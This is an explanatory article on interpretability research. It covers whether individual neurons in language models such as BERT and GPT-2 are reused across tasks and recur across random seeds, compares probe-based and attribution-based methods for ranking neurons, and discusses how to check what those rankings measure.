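# General-purpose neurons in pre-trained language models: reuse across tasks and stability across random seeds

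## What it means for a neuron to be general-purpose and stable

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and transforms those lists over many layers. Pre-training, the long first phase of learning from a very large body of text, sets the weights that control these transformations. Neurons are individual numbers that the model computes inside its layers, and some of them vary with recognisable properties of the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports a neuron in GPT-2 family models that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another that is active in medical writing.

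A general-purpose neuron would do the same job in many tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. A stable neuron would reappear if someone retrained the model from a different random seed. Both properties matter for understanding a model through its parts, because a catalogue of neurons is more useful if each entry explains many behaviours, and it stays useful only if the next model contains the same neurons. But researchers use "neuron" for two different objects, and they use "general-purpose" and "stable" even more loosely.

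### Two things called a neuron

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers). Each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector on its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks have added so far.

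A representation neuron is one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs for a token. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the word "neuron" this way even when the vector is the output of a whole transformer block. They count the same coordinate at different layers as separate neurons, so the base version of BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, has 9,984 neurons (768 coordinates at each of 13 layers, counting the embedding).

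An MLP neuron is a hidden unit inside the feed-forward block. The block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the normalised residual-stream vector, the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Neuron $j$ has its own input weights, row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$, which determine its activation:

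$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^{j})$$

Neuron $j$ also has its own output weights, column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$, and adds $a_j$ times that column to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. GPT2-medium has 98,304 MLP neurons across all its layers.

Results on representation neurons do not carry over to MLP neurons, or the reverse, because each representation neuron sums contributions from thousands of MLP neurons, and each MLP neuron contributes to all the coordinates. If a few coordinates are enough to identify nouns, we still don't know how many MLP neurons produced that information. An MLP neuron could also recur in every retrained model without any coordinate recurring, if its output weights pointed in a different direction each time. Setting a coordinate to zero removes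 what all earlier blocks have added to it, while setting an MLP neuron to zero removes only that neuron's contribution.

Researchers often look for informative representation neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on "dog" and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) on "eat". A probe for nouns might learn the weights (4, 0.1, 0) and the offset −2, and label a word a noun when the weighted sum plus the offset is above zero. "Dog" then scores 1.62 and "eat" −1.57. The decision depends almost entirely on neuron 1, and some methods use such weights to rank neurons by importance. In BERT, Durrani and colleagues retrained a part-of-speech probe on just the 400 top-ranked neurons and got 95.86 per cent accuracy, against 96.04 per cent with all 9,984. A good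 probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the model's own later layers use it.

### Three readings of "general-purpose"

People call a neuron general-purpose when it is active on most inputs, when it ranks high for several tasks, or when it computes one feature that the model uses in several tasks. Only the third sense describes reuse that would help explain the model, and a neuron can fit the first two without computing a shared feature.

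Removing a neuron can damage many tasks even if the neuron carries no information useful for them. For example, a neuron might output about 6.0 on every token, whatever the text. Its output is the same for nouns and verbs, and for praise and complaint, but later layers have adjusted to that constant during training. Setting it to zero shifts their inputs and damages part-of-speech tagging, sentiment classification and arithmetic, so a ranking based on damage would put the neuron near the top for every task.

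Always-active neurons of roughly this sort exist. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) follows up Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) concludes that such coordinates have a fairly narrow function, mostly helping to predict frequent tokens. Frequent tokens appear in nearly every text, so such a coordinate can matter almost everywhere without contributing anything specific to grammar or sentiment.

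The invented neuron could instead stay near zero on most tokens but output 3.0 on past-tense verbs and city names. A probe for tense and a probe for place names would then both give it a large weight. It would be in the top-k set (the k highest-ranked neurons) for both tasks, so anyone counting the neurons the two sets share would record it as reused. But the tense task uses its response to verbs and the place-name task uses its response to cities, and these responses are unrelated.

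A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle visual feature common to all three. For language models, the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron of a small model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. When neurons respond to several patterns each, two tasks can easily share some of their top neurons without sharing any feature.

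By contrast, a neuron that outputs 3.0 on plural nouns is general-purpose if the model uses it both to choose "are" over "is" and to choose "they" over "it". It would rank high for two tasks, just like the verb-and-city neuron, so rankings alone cannot distinguish them. A researcher has to check which inputs activate the neuron within each task, then change its value and see how the model's output changes. Raising the value on a singular noun should make the model more likely to choose "are" in one task and "they" in the other.

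### What changes between one run and the next

Calling a neuron stable means nothing unless we specify what varies. Gurnee and colleagues list many candidates, including the random seed, model size, data order and fine-tuning.

The pre-training seed is the random number that sets a model's initial weights and often the order of its training text. Changing it produces a separately trained model, with every neuron learned from scratch. The fine-tuning seed applies when someone trains a pre-trained model further on a particular task. It sets the starting weights of the newly added output layer and the order of the task's examples. All fine-tuned copies start from the same pre-trained weights, so neuron 17 in one copy and neuron 17 in another are modified versions of the same original neuron. The probe seed sets a probe's starting weights and training order, and changing it leaves the language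 model unchanged. The data sample is the set of sentences on which a researcher measures activations, and changing it can alter a ranking of neurons even when every seed stays the same.

Testing whether neurons recur in a new model requires changing the pre-training seed. Durrani and colleagues average their accuracies over three runs, but they study a single pre-trained BERT, so the averaging does not show whether another BERT would have similar neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT2-small models with each other, and did the same for five GPT2-medium models, all trained on the same data with different seeds. They considered a new seed the smallest possible change, and so treated agreement between seeds as a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect between models that differ more. A neuron ranking that repeats perfectly over ten probe seeds still describes only one model. If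 the ranking changes between probe seeds, that variation will make two models look less alike than they are.

### Relabelling and the preferred basis

Models from different pre-training seeds pose a problem that fine-tuned copies do not, because the number a neuron carries means nothing outside its own model. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to see why:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

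ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At $x = 3$ the two neurons output 2 and 0, and $f$ is 4. At $x = -2$ they output 0 and 2, and $f$ is 6. If we swap the neurons, each with its input and output weights, neuron 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The network then adds the same two terms in the other order, so its output is the same for every $x$.

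The same holds for a full MLP layer. If $\mathbf{P}$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

because $\sigma$ treats each entry separately, and it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) sets out the general case for networks with many layers. A layer of $m$ neurons has $m!$ orderings that all compute the same function, and nothing in training favours one over another. Neuron 17 in one model therefore has no reason to match neuron 17 in the next, and a fair comparison has to search the other model for the best partner. Gurnee and colleagues do this by correlating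 activations and subtracting the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons.

That subtraction makes sense only if the neurons' axes are special. A rotation replaces each neuron with a blend of several and, unlike a reordering, changes what an MLP layer computes. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The nonlinearity acts only along the neurons' axes, which encourages training to give a feature an axis of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, also known as a preferred basis, and uses the word "neuron" only for them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) likewise considers MLP neurons more likely than rotated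 axes to mean something individually. Features are not guaranteed to align with neurons, though, and Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that the MLP neurons of language models had proved much harder to understand than their theory suggested.

For representation neurons the argument is weaker, since no such nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. Every block reads its input from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its output back through another. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to compensate would therefore give the same model in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues (2023) did this to a transformer whose normalisation step they had altered so that it, too, did not depend on the choice of axes. The rotation changed the model's loss by less than a change of random seed does.

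By that reasoning, the coordinates of a trained model should look like random directions, but they do not. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values somewhere in a test batch, while after a random rotation the activations followed an ordinary bell curve. Elhage and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, but they do not claim to have proved it. In a follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus found no preferred basis in the residual stream when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. Their language model had only 12 million parameters, so the explanation is better supported for small models than for large ones.

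More recent work tests whether ordinary coordinates, not just outliers, carry meaning of their own. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual stream of a small model with those of 12 others. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in all 12 pairs, and in a separate comparison over the course of training, their advantage started near zero and grew. The effect therefore looks real but small, since most of the measured agreement remains after a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues add that a preferred axis can still be polysemantic, since it only has to carry more information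 about something than a random direction would.

### The universality hypothesis and its rival

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture repeatedly appeared in different image networks. They define a feature as a direction, and a single neuron is a special case of a direction, so the hypothesis could hold for features without holding for neurons.

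The opposing view is that many different networks can do the same job, so a new random start may well produce a different one. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks reached six distinct solutions in two families whose internal representations were nearly uncorrelated. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly reports that larger networks "do not converge to a unique basis".

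## Ranking neurons by their importance for a task

To find out whether two tasks rely on the same neurons, a researcher first needs a list of the neurons that matter for each. Testing every possible set is impractical because a layer of 768 neurons has about 2 × 10²² different sets of ten. Picking the best set of a given size is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which define importance in different ways.

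Linear probes, Gaussian probes and a method called Probeless use labelled examples, such as words tagged as nouns or verbs, to examine how the neurons' values differ between labels. Attribution patching instead estimates how much each neuron affects the model's own answer.

### The weights of a linear probe

The oldest of these methods comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* for recurrent translation and language models. They train one linear probe on all the neurons at once. For a word with activations $\mathbf{z}$, the probe gives each label $l$ the probability

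$$P_\theta(l \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot \mathbf{z})}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot \mathbf{z})}$$

where $\theta_l$ holds one weight per neuron. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid \mathbf{z}_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the correct labels become more probable. The other two form the elastic-net penalty, which penalizes large weights. The L1 penalty, $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, sums the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, sums their squares.

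The two penalties treat similar neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have identical values, and their weights in the probe must total 4. The L1 sum is 4 whether one neuron takes all the weight or each takes 2, so L1 does not determine how the weight is divided. The L2 sum is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, so L2 favours an even split. L1 is still useful because it pushes small weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list. With both penalties, the probe can drop uninformative neurons without making an arbitrary choice between near-duplicates that could change from run to run.

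Ranking neurons for a single label then only requires sorting them by the absolute value of their weights, since a large negative weight shifts the decision as much as a large positive one. For a task with many labels, Dalvi and colleagues merge the lists for each label. For each label, they add up the absolute weights and select the highest-weighted neurons that together make up a small percentage of the total. They put the neurons selected for any label at the top of the merged ranking, then raise the percentage step by step, adding newly selected neurons to the end.

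Antverg and Belinkov (2021) observed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this merging gives every label an equal share of the ranking, regardless of how many neurons are important for it. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons from the second label rank above five important ones from the first. They instead average each neuron's absolute weight over all labels, which worked better in their early experiments and was better suited to large sets of labels.

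The ranking also depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Dalvi and colleagues chose them by hand from a grid. On English part-of-speech tagging, accuracy was 94.01 per cent without penalties and 93.40 per cent with both set to 10⁻⁵, the value they adopted. The strongest penalties cut it to 14.30 per cent. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by computing a score for each pair of values:

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \alpha(A_t - A_b) - \beta(A_z - A_l)$$

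$A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20 per cent of neurons and the rest are set to zero, and $A_b$ is the same for the bottom 20 per cent. $A_z$ is the accuracy without any penalty, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with the penalties being tested. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.5, the search favours penalties that separate the top neurons from the bottom ones while losing little accuracy.

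Durrani and colleagues then look for a minimal neuron set, the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that does about as well as the whole model. They train a probe on all the neurons, rank them, and train a new probe on the top few. They add 1 per cent of the neurons at a time until the new probe's accuracy is within a chosen margin of the first probe's, usually half a percentage point.

### Adding neurons one at a time with a Gaussian probe

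A neuron's weight in a linear probe reflects what it contributes alongside all the other neurons. A more direct approach is to measure how well a small set of neurons predicts the label by itself. The set can be built greedily, starting with the best single neuron and repeatedly adding the one that helps most in combination with those already chosen. This takes a lot of computation with ordinary probes, because each candidate set needs a new probe. Selecting 50 of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer would take about 38,400 probes for one grammatical property.

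Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid the retraining by assuming that the activations for each label follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Let $p(\mathbf{h} \mid v)$ be the height of label $v$'s curve at the activations $\mathbf{h}$. The probability of each label then follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{h} \mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} p(\mathbf{h} \mid v')\,p(v')}$$

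Two quantities fix the curve for label $v$: the vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_v$ holds each neuron's mean for that label, and the matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_v$ holds the variances and the covariance of every pair of neurons. To get a probe for neurons 3 and 17 alone, one keeps entries 3 and 17 of the mean and the matching rows and columns of the matrix. If $C$ is the set so far, the next neuron is

$$j^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{j \notin C} \sum_n \log p\big(v^{(n)} \mid \mathbf{h}^{(n)}_{C \cup \{j\}}\big)$$

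where the sum runs over words that the probe did not see in training.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages, for attributes such as tense, number and gender. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons held a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute, and further neurons added little. In English, two neurons were enough to largely separate present from past tense.

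Greedy selection can miss the best set, since the best pair of neurons need not include the best single neuron. The method also assumes that neurons follow a Gaussian distribution, and some do not. As a result, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' estimates of the information about a label fell after a certain number of neurons, although adding neurons cannot reduce the true information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same deterioration, and its own probes did far better on large sets of neurons. The Gaussian method also needs plenty of data for each label, as a covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added a statistical prior to keep the covariance estimates usable and left out attribute values with fewer than 100 distinct words.

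### Differences between class means

Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, trains nothing. It computes the mean activation vector $\mathbf{q}(z)$ of the words with each label $z$, then adds up the absolute differences between labels:

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{z, z'} \lvert \mathbf{q}(z) - \mathbf{q}(z') \rvert$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{r}$ is one neuron's score, and sorting these scores ranks the neurons. With two labels, the ranking depends only on how far apart the two means are.

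With many labels, the sum favours neurons that divide the labels broadly. In a task with 44 labels, a neuron that is high on one label and low on the rest contributes to 43 pairs, while a neuron that is high on 22 labels and low on the other 22 contributes to 484. If the gap between high and low is the same, the second neuron scores about 11 times as much. Dalvi and colleagues' merging has the opposite tendency, since it places the strongest neurons for every label near the top, including neurons that matter only for that label. The two rankings could therefore lead to different counts of the neurons that tasks share, even with the same model and data.

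### Why two rankings can disagree

The methods can disagree even with two labels and perfect data. An example with three hypothetical neurons illustrates this. The neurons respond to equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, and their values are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations for both kinds of noun.

| Neuron | Mean, singular | Mean, plural | Variance | Correlation with other neurons |
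|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 16 | none |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 with C |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 with B |

Probeless compares the means, which differ by 3, 1 and 0, so it ranks the neurons A, B, C. For a linear probe, the best weights in this setting are

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{plural}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{singular}})$$

Neuron A is independent of the others, so its weight is 3/16, or about 0.19. The weights of B and C come from inverting their shared covariance matrix:

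$$\begin{pmatrix} w_B \\ w_C \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

By absolute weight the order is B, C, A. The neuron that Probeless puts first comes last.

Variance explains part of the disagreement. A's means are far apart, but its values vary so much that A alone classifies only 65 per cent of nouns correctly, compared with 69 per cent for B. Dividing each neuron's difference in means by its standard deviation gives 0.75 for A, 1 for B and still zero for C, which puts B ahead of A.

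C ranks high in the linear ranking because it is correlated with B. On its own, C classifies nouns no better than chance, but its random fluctuations largely match B's. Subtracting 0.8 times C from B leaves the difference between plural and singular at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. B and C together classify 80 per cent of nouns correctly, compared with 73 per cent for A and B. Greedy selection with an accurate Gaussian probe would therefore also give the order B, C, A.

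Which order is better depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict number from two neurons should use B and C. But C does not respond to number. If it also cancelled noise in a second task, it would appear in both top-k sets and look like a reused neuron.

Strong penalties would change the linear ranking to A, B, C. When the penalties keep every weight close to zero, each weight depends on how steeply the loss falls as that weight first moves away from zero. With two equally common labels, that slope is proportional to the difference in means, which Probeless measures. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warned that rankings based on weights are sensitive to variance, correlated neurons and the penalties, and all three affect the ranking in this example.

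Rankings from different methods agree to some extent. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 neurons from the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Three random sets of that size would share about 1.7 neurons on average, and the three methods shared more than that in every case. Of the three pairs of methods, linear and Probeless usually overlapped the most.

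### How few neurons the tagging tasks need

Durrani and colleagues used the linear method on four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, XLNet, the recurrent model ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. In their four tasks, the probe labels words. Part-of-speech tagging has 44 labels, and semantic tagging has 73, for categories such as locations and events. Chunking has 22 labels, which mark where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging has 1,272, each describing how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the label of a transitive verb shows that the verb takes a subject on one side and an object on the other.

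The results for BERT's 9,984 representation neurons are below, in per cent correct. For the three middle columns, Durrani and colleagues set all but one fifth of a trained probe's input neurons to zero, without retraining it. For the last column, they trained a new probe on the minimal set.

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Minimal set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
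| Part of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 | 95.86 (400 neurons) |
| Semantic tags | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 | 92.12 (400 neurons) |
| Chunking | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 | 94.99 (1,000 neurons) |
| CCG | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 | 92.36 (1,500 neurons) |

Part-of-speech and semantic tagging each needed only 4 per cent of the neurons, against 15 per cent for CCG. For part-of-speech tagging, the top fifth of neurons beat a random fifth by 62 points, so the probe depended on the top-ranked neurons. For CCG the gap was only 4 points, so the ranking was barely better than chance at selecting useful neurons. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information for complex tasks is more distributed across the network, and therefore redundant. If many neurons carry overlapping information about a word's syntactic role, any large sample of them will contain much of that information.

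Some of the difference could come from the method. The search chose an L1 penalty for CCG a hundred times weaker than the one for part of speech, and an L2 penalty ten thousand times weaker. Weak penalties let the probe spread its weights over more neurons, however the model distributes information. Merging labels may also blur the ranking, because a fifth of BERT is 1,997 neurons, or fewer than two for each CCG label. Neither explanation is enough alone. Semantic tagging used the same penalties as part of speech, but its gap was only 20 points. ELMo had the same CCG penalties as BERT and fewer neurons per label, yet its top fifth beat a random fifth by 27 points. Redundancy in BERT remains the most plausible main cause, but the 4-point gap is not a clean measure of it.

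Minimal sets also need careful interpretation, because their size depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. When Durrani and colleagues raised the allowed loss from half a point to two points, BERT's set shrank from 400 to 250 neurons for part of speech and from 1,500 to 698 for CCG. A minimal set is sufficient for a task, but other neurons can hold much of the same information. Dalvi and colleagues had found this earlier in a translation model. Their probe for English part of speech scored 93.5 per cent with all neurons and 15.8 per cent when they set all but the lowest-ranked tenth to zero. A new probe trained on that lowest-ranked tenth reached 80.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for one trained on the highest-ranked tenth. Two tasks could therefore have minimal sets with no neurons in common even though much of the information for both was available in the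 same neurons.

### Estimating influence with attribution patching

Unlike the three methods so far, activation patching tests whether the model uses the information found in its neurons. A researcher runs the model on an original input and on an alternative that has a different correct answer. The researcher then replaces one neuron's activation in the original run with its value from the alternative and records how the output changes. This needs a new run for every neuron, so ranking all the MLP neurons of GPT2-medium would take 98,304 extra runs for each pair of inputs.

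Attribution patching replaces those runs with a linear estimate. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use it to rank the MLP neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. One of their pairs is "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", with the answers 101 and 102. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

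where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the alternative one. The derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation, so $s_i$ estimates how much $L$ would fall if the neuron took its value from the other input. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for all neurons at once. The whole ranking therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

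Suppose the inputs are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and $L$ compares "are" with "is". A neuron with activation 3.0 on the first input, 0 on the second, and a derivative of 0.2 scores 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6. Another neuron's activation might differ by 5.0 between the inputs, but with a derivative of 0.01 it scores only 0.05. A probe for number could easily rank this second neuron first because it distinguishes the two inputs clearly, even though it has almost no effect on the verb.

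The always-active neuron from the previous section, which outputs 6.0 on every token, scores zero here because its activation does not change between the inputs. This prevents neurons that carry no specific information from ranking highly just because removing them damages the model. However, the score can also miss neurons that a task needs. A neuron that detects addition problems has the same activation for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so it scores zero even if the model could not do arithmetic without it.

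Han and colleagues compute scores only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that detects the plural earlier, at "keys", gets a score only for what it does at that last position. They add up each neuron's scores over all pairs in a task and keep the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons with positive totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, which excludes neurons that push against the correct answer.

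The linear estimate can be inaccurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared it with true activation patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, scoring connections between components rather than single neurons. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. In the outliers they examined, the output changed nonlinearly with the activation, and the slope at the starting point overstated the total change. The method fails completely if the researcher measures the distance from the model's original output instead of a logit difference, because the derivative of that distance is zero at the starting point.

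An inaccurate estimate can still produce a useful ranking. Earlier researchers had worked out the important connections for three tasks by hand, and Syed and colleagues' ranking recovered those connections better overall than a much slower method based on activation patching. Later work tries to reduce the error. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a variant that integrates the gradient instead of using its value at one point, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes.

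### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled words | One probe for each pair of penalties tried | Information present, given all the other neurons |
| Gaussian probe | Labelled words, many per label | One fit, then a greedy search | Information present in a small set |
| Probeless | Labelled words | Averaging and sorting | Differences in mean activation |
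| Attribution patching | Matched inputs with different answers | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | Approximate influence on the answer |

For a model the size of BERT, compute time rarely decides which method to use. Durrani and colleagues needed 12 hours on average for a task, including the penalty search. The number of labels matters more. A linear probe can handle the 1,272 labels of CCG, but a Gaussian probe would need to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each label, and the rare labels have too few examples for that. The Gaussian probe is better suited to finding a few neurons that together predict a property with a handful of common values, such as tense. Probeless is a sensible first pass over many properties or layers, and it will not give a high rank to a neuron like C that only cancels noise.

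To claim that a model uses a neuron in several tasks, we need evidence that the neuron affects the model's output. Of the four methods, attribution patching comes closest to providing this, but many tasks lack suitable pairs of inputs. It is easy to change "key" to "keys", but much harder to turn a noun into a verb while keeping the rest of the sentence natural and the number of tokens the same. Han and colleagues discard pairs of unequal length, keep only problems on which the model answers both versions correctly, and require at least 60 per cent of a task's problems to pass that test. A property that the model represents but does not use in its answers therefore gets no attribution ranking, though a probe can still rank the neurons that carry it.

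## Checking what a ranking measures

A method can produce the same ranking every time and still put the wrong neurons first. Suppose we rank neurons by their mean activation. The always-active neuron from the first section outputs 6.0 on every token, so its mean is 6.0 in any sample of text, and it ranks near the top for every task. This ranking is repeatable, but it doesn't measure which neurons matter for nouns, sentiment or arithmetic.

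*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared several ranking methods in five language models by disabling the rows of the weight matrices that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is right, disabling those rows should do little harm. The ranking by mean activation hardly changed with the size of the text sample, yet disabling its lowest rows badly damaged the model's predictions. Rankings based on attribution did much better. With one of them, Gemma 3 12B still had an average benchmark accuracy of 0.503 after 30 per cent of its rows were disabled. With rankings that did not use attribution, accuracy in the larger models fell to about 0.28, the level of random guessing.

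### Whether the probe has memorised the words

A probe's ranking of neurons depends on what information the probe uses. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well at part-of-speech tagging by identifying each word and assigning its usual label. The top-ranked neurons would then be the ones that identify words. These neurons would also rank high for semantic tagging, where the word also largely determines the label, so the overlap between the two tasks would be little evidence that the neurons encode grammar or meaning.

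Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every distinct word a random label and keep it fixed in all sentences, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. They draw the labels with roughly the frequencies of the real ones. Grammar is no help in this control task, and the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

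$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The results below are percentages for part-of-speech probes on the first layer of ELMo. Hewitt and Liang restricted the probes in the last two rows to ten dimensions.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
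| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and learned nearly all of the control task's random labels. Cutting it to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Linear probes were the most selective, but even they memorised most of the control task, so using a linear probe does not prevent memorisation.

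Low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It does not show that the model lacks the property. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With a linear probe for parts of speech, ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for an untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer. Yet the probe's accuracy there was 96.6 per cent, slightly below the first layer and barely above the 96.3 per cent it reached on the untrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

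*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks bear little resemblance to language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, and the best possible model for the task only memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading: a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but a separate test indicated the opposite. The word still determines its random label, so activations that identify the word contain all the information needed to look up the label. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure of how much a model has learned.

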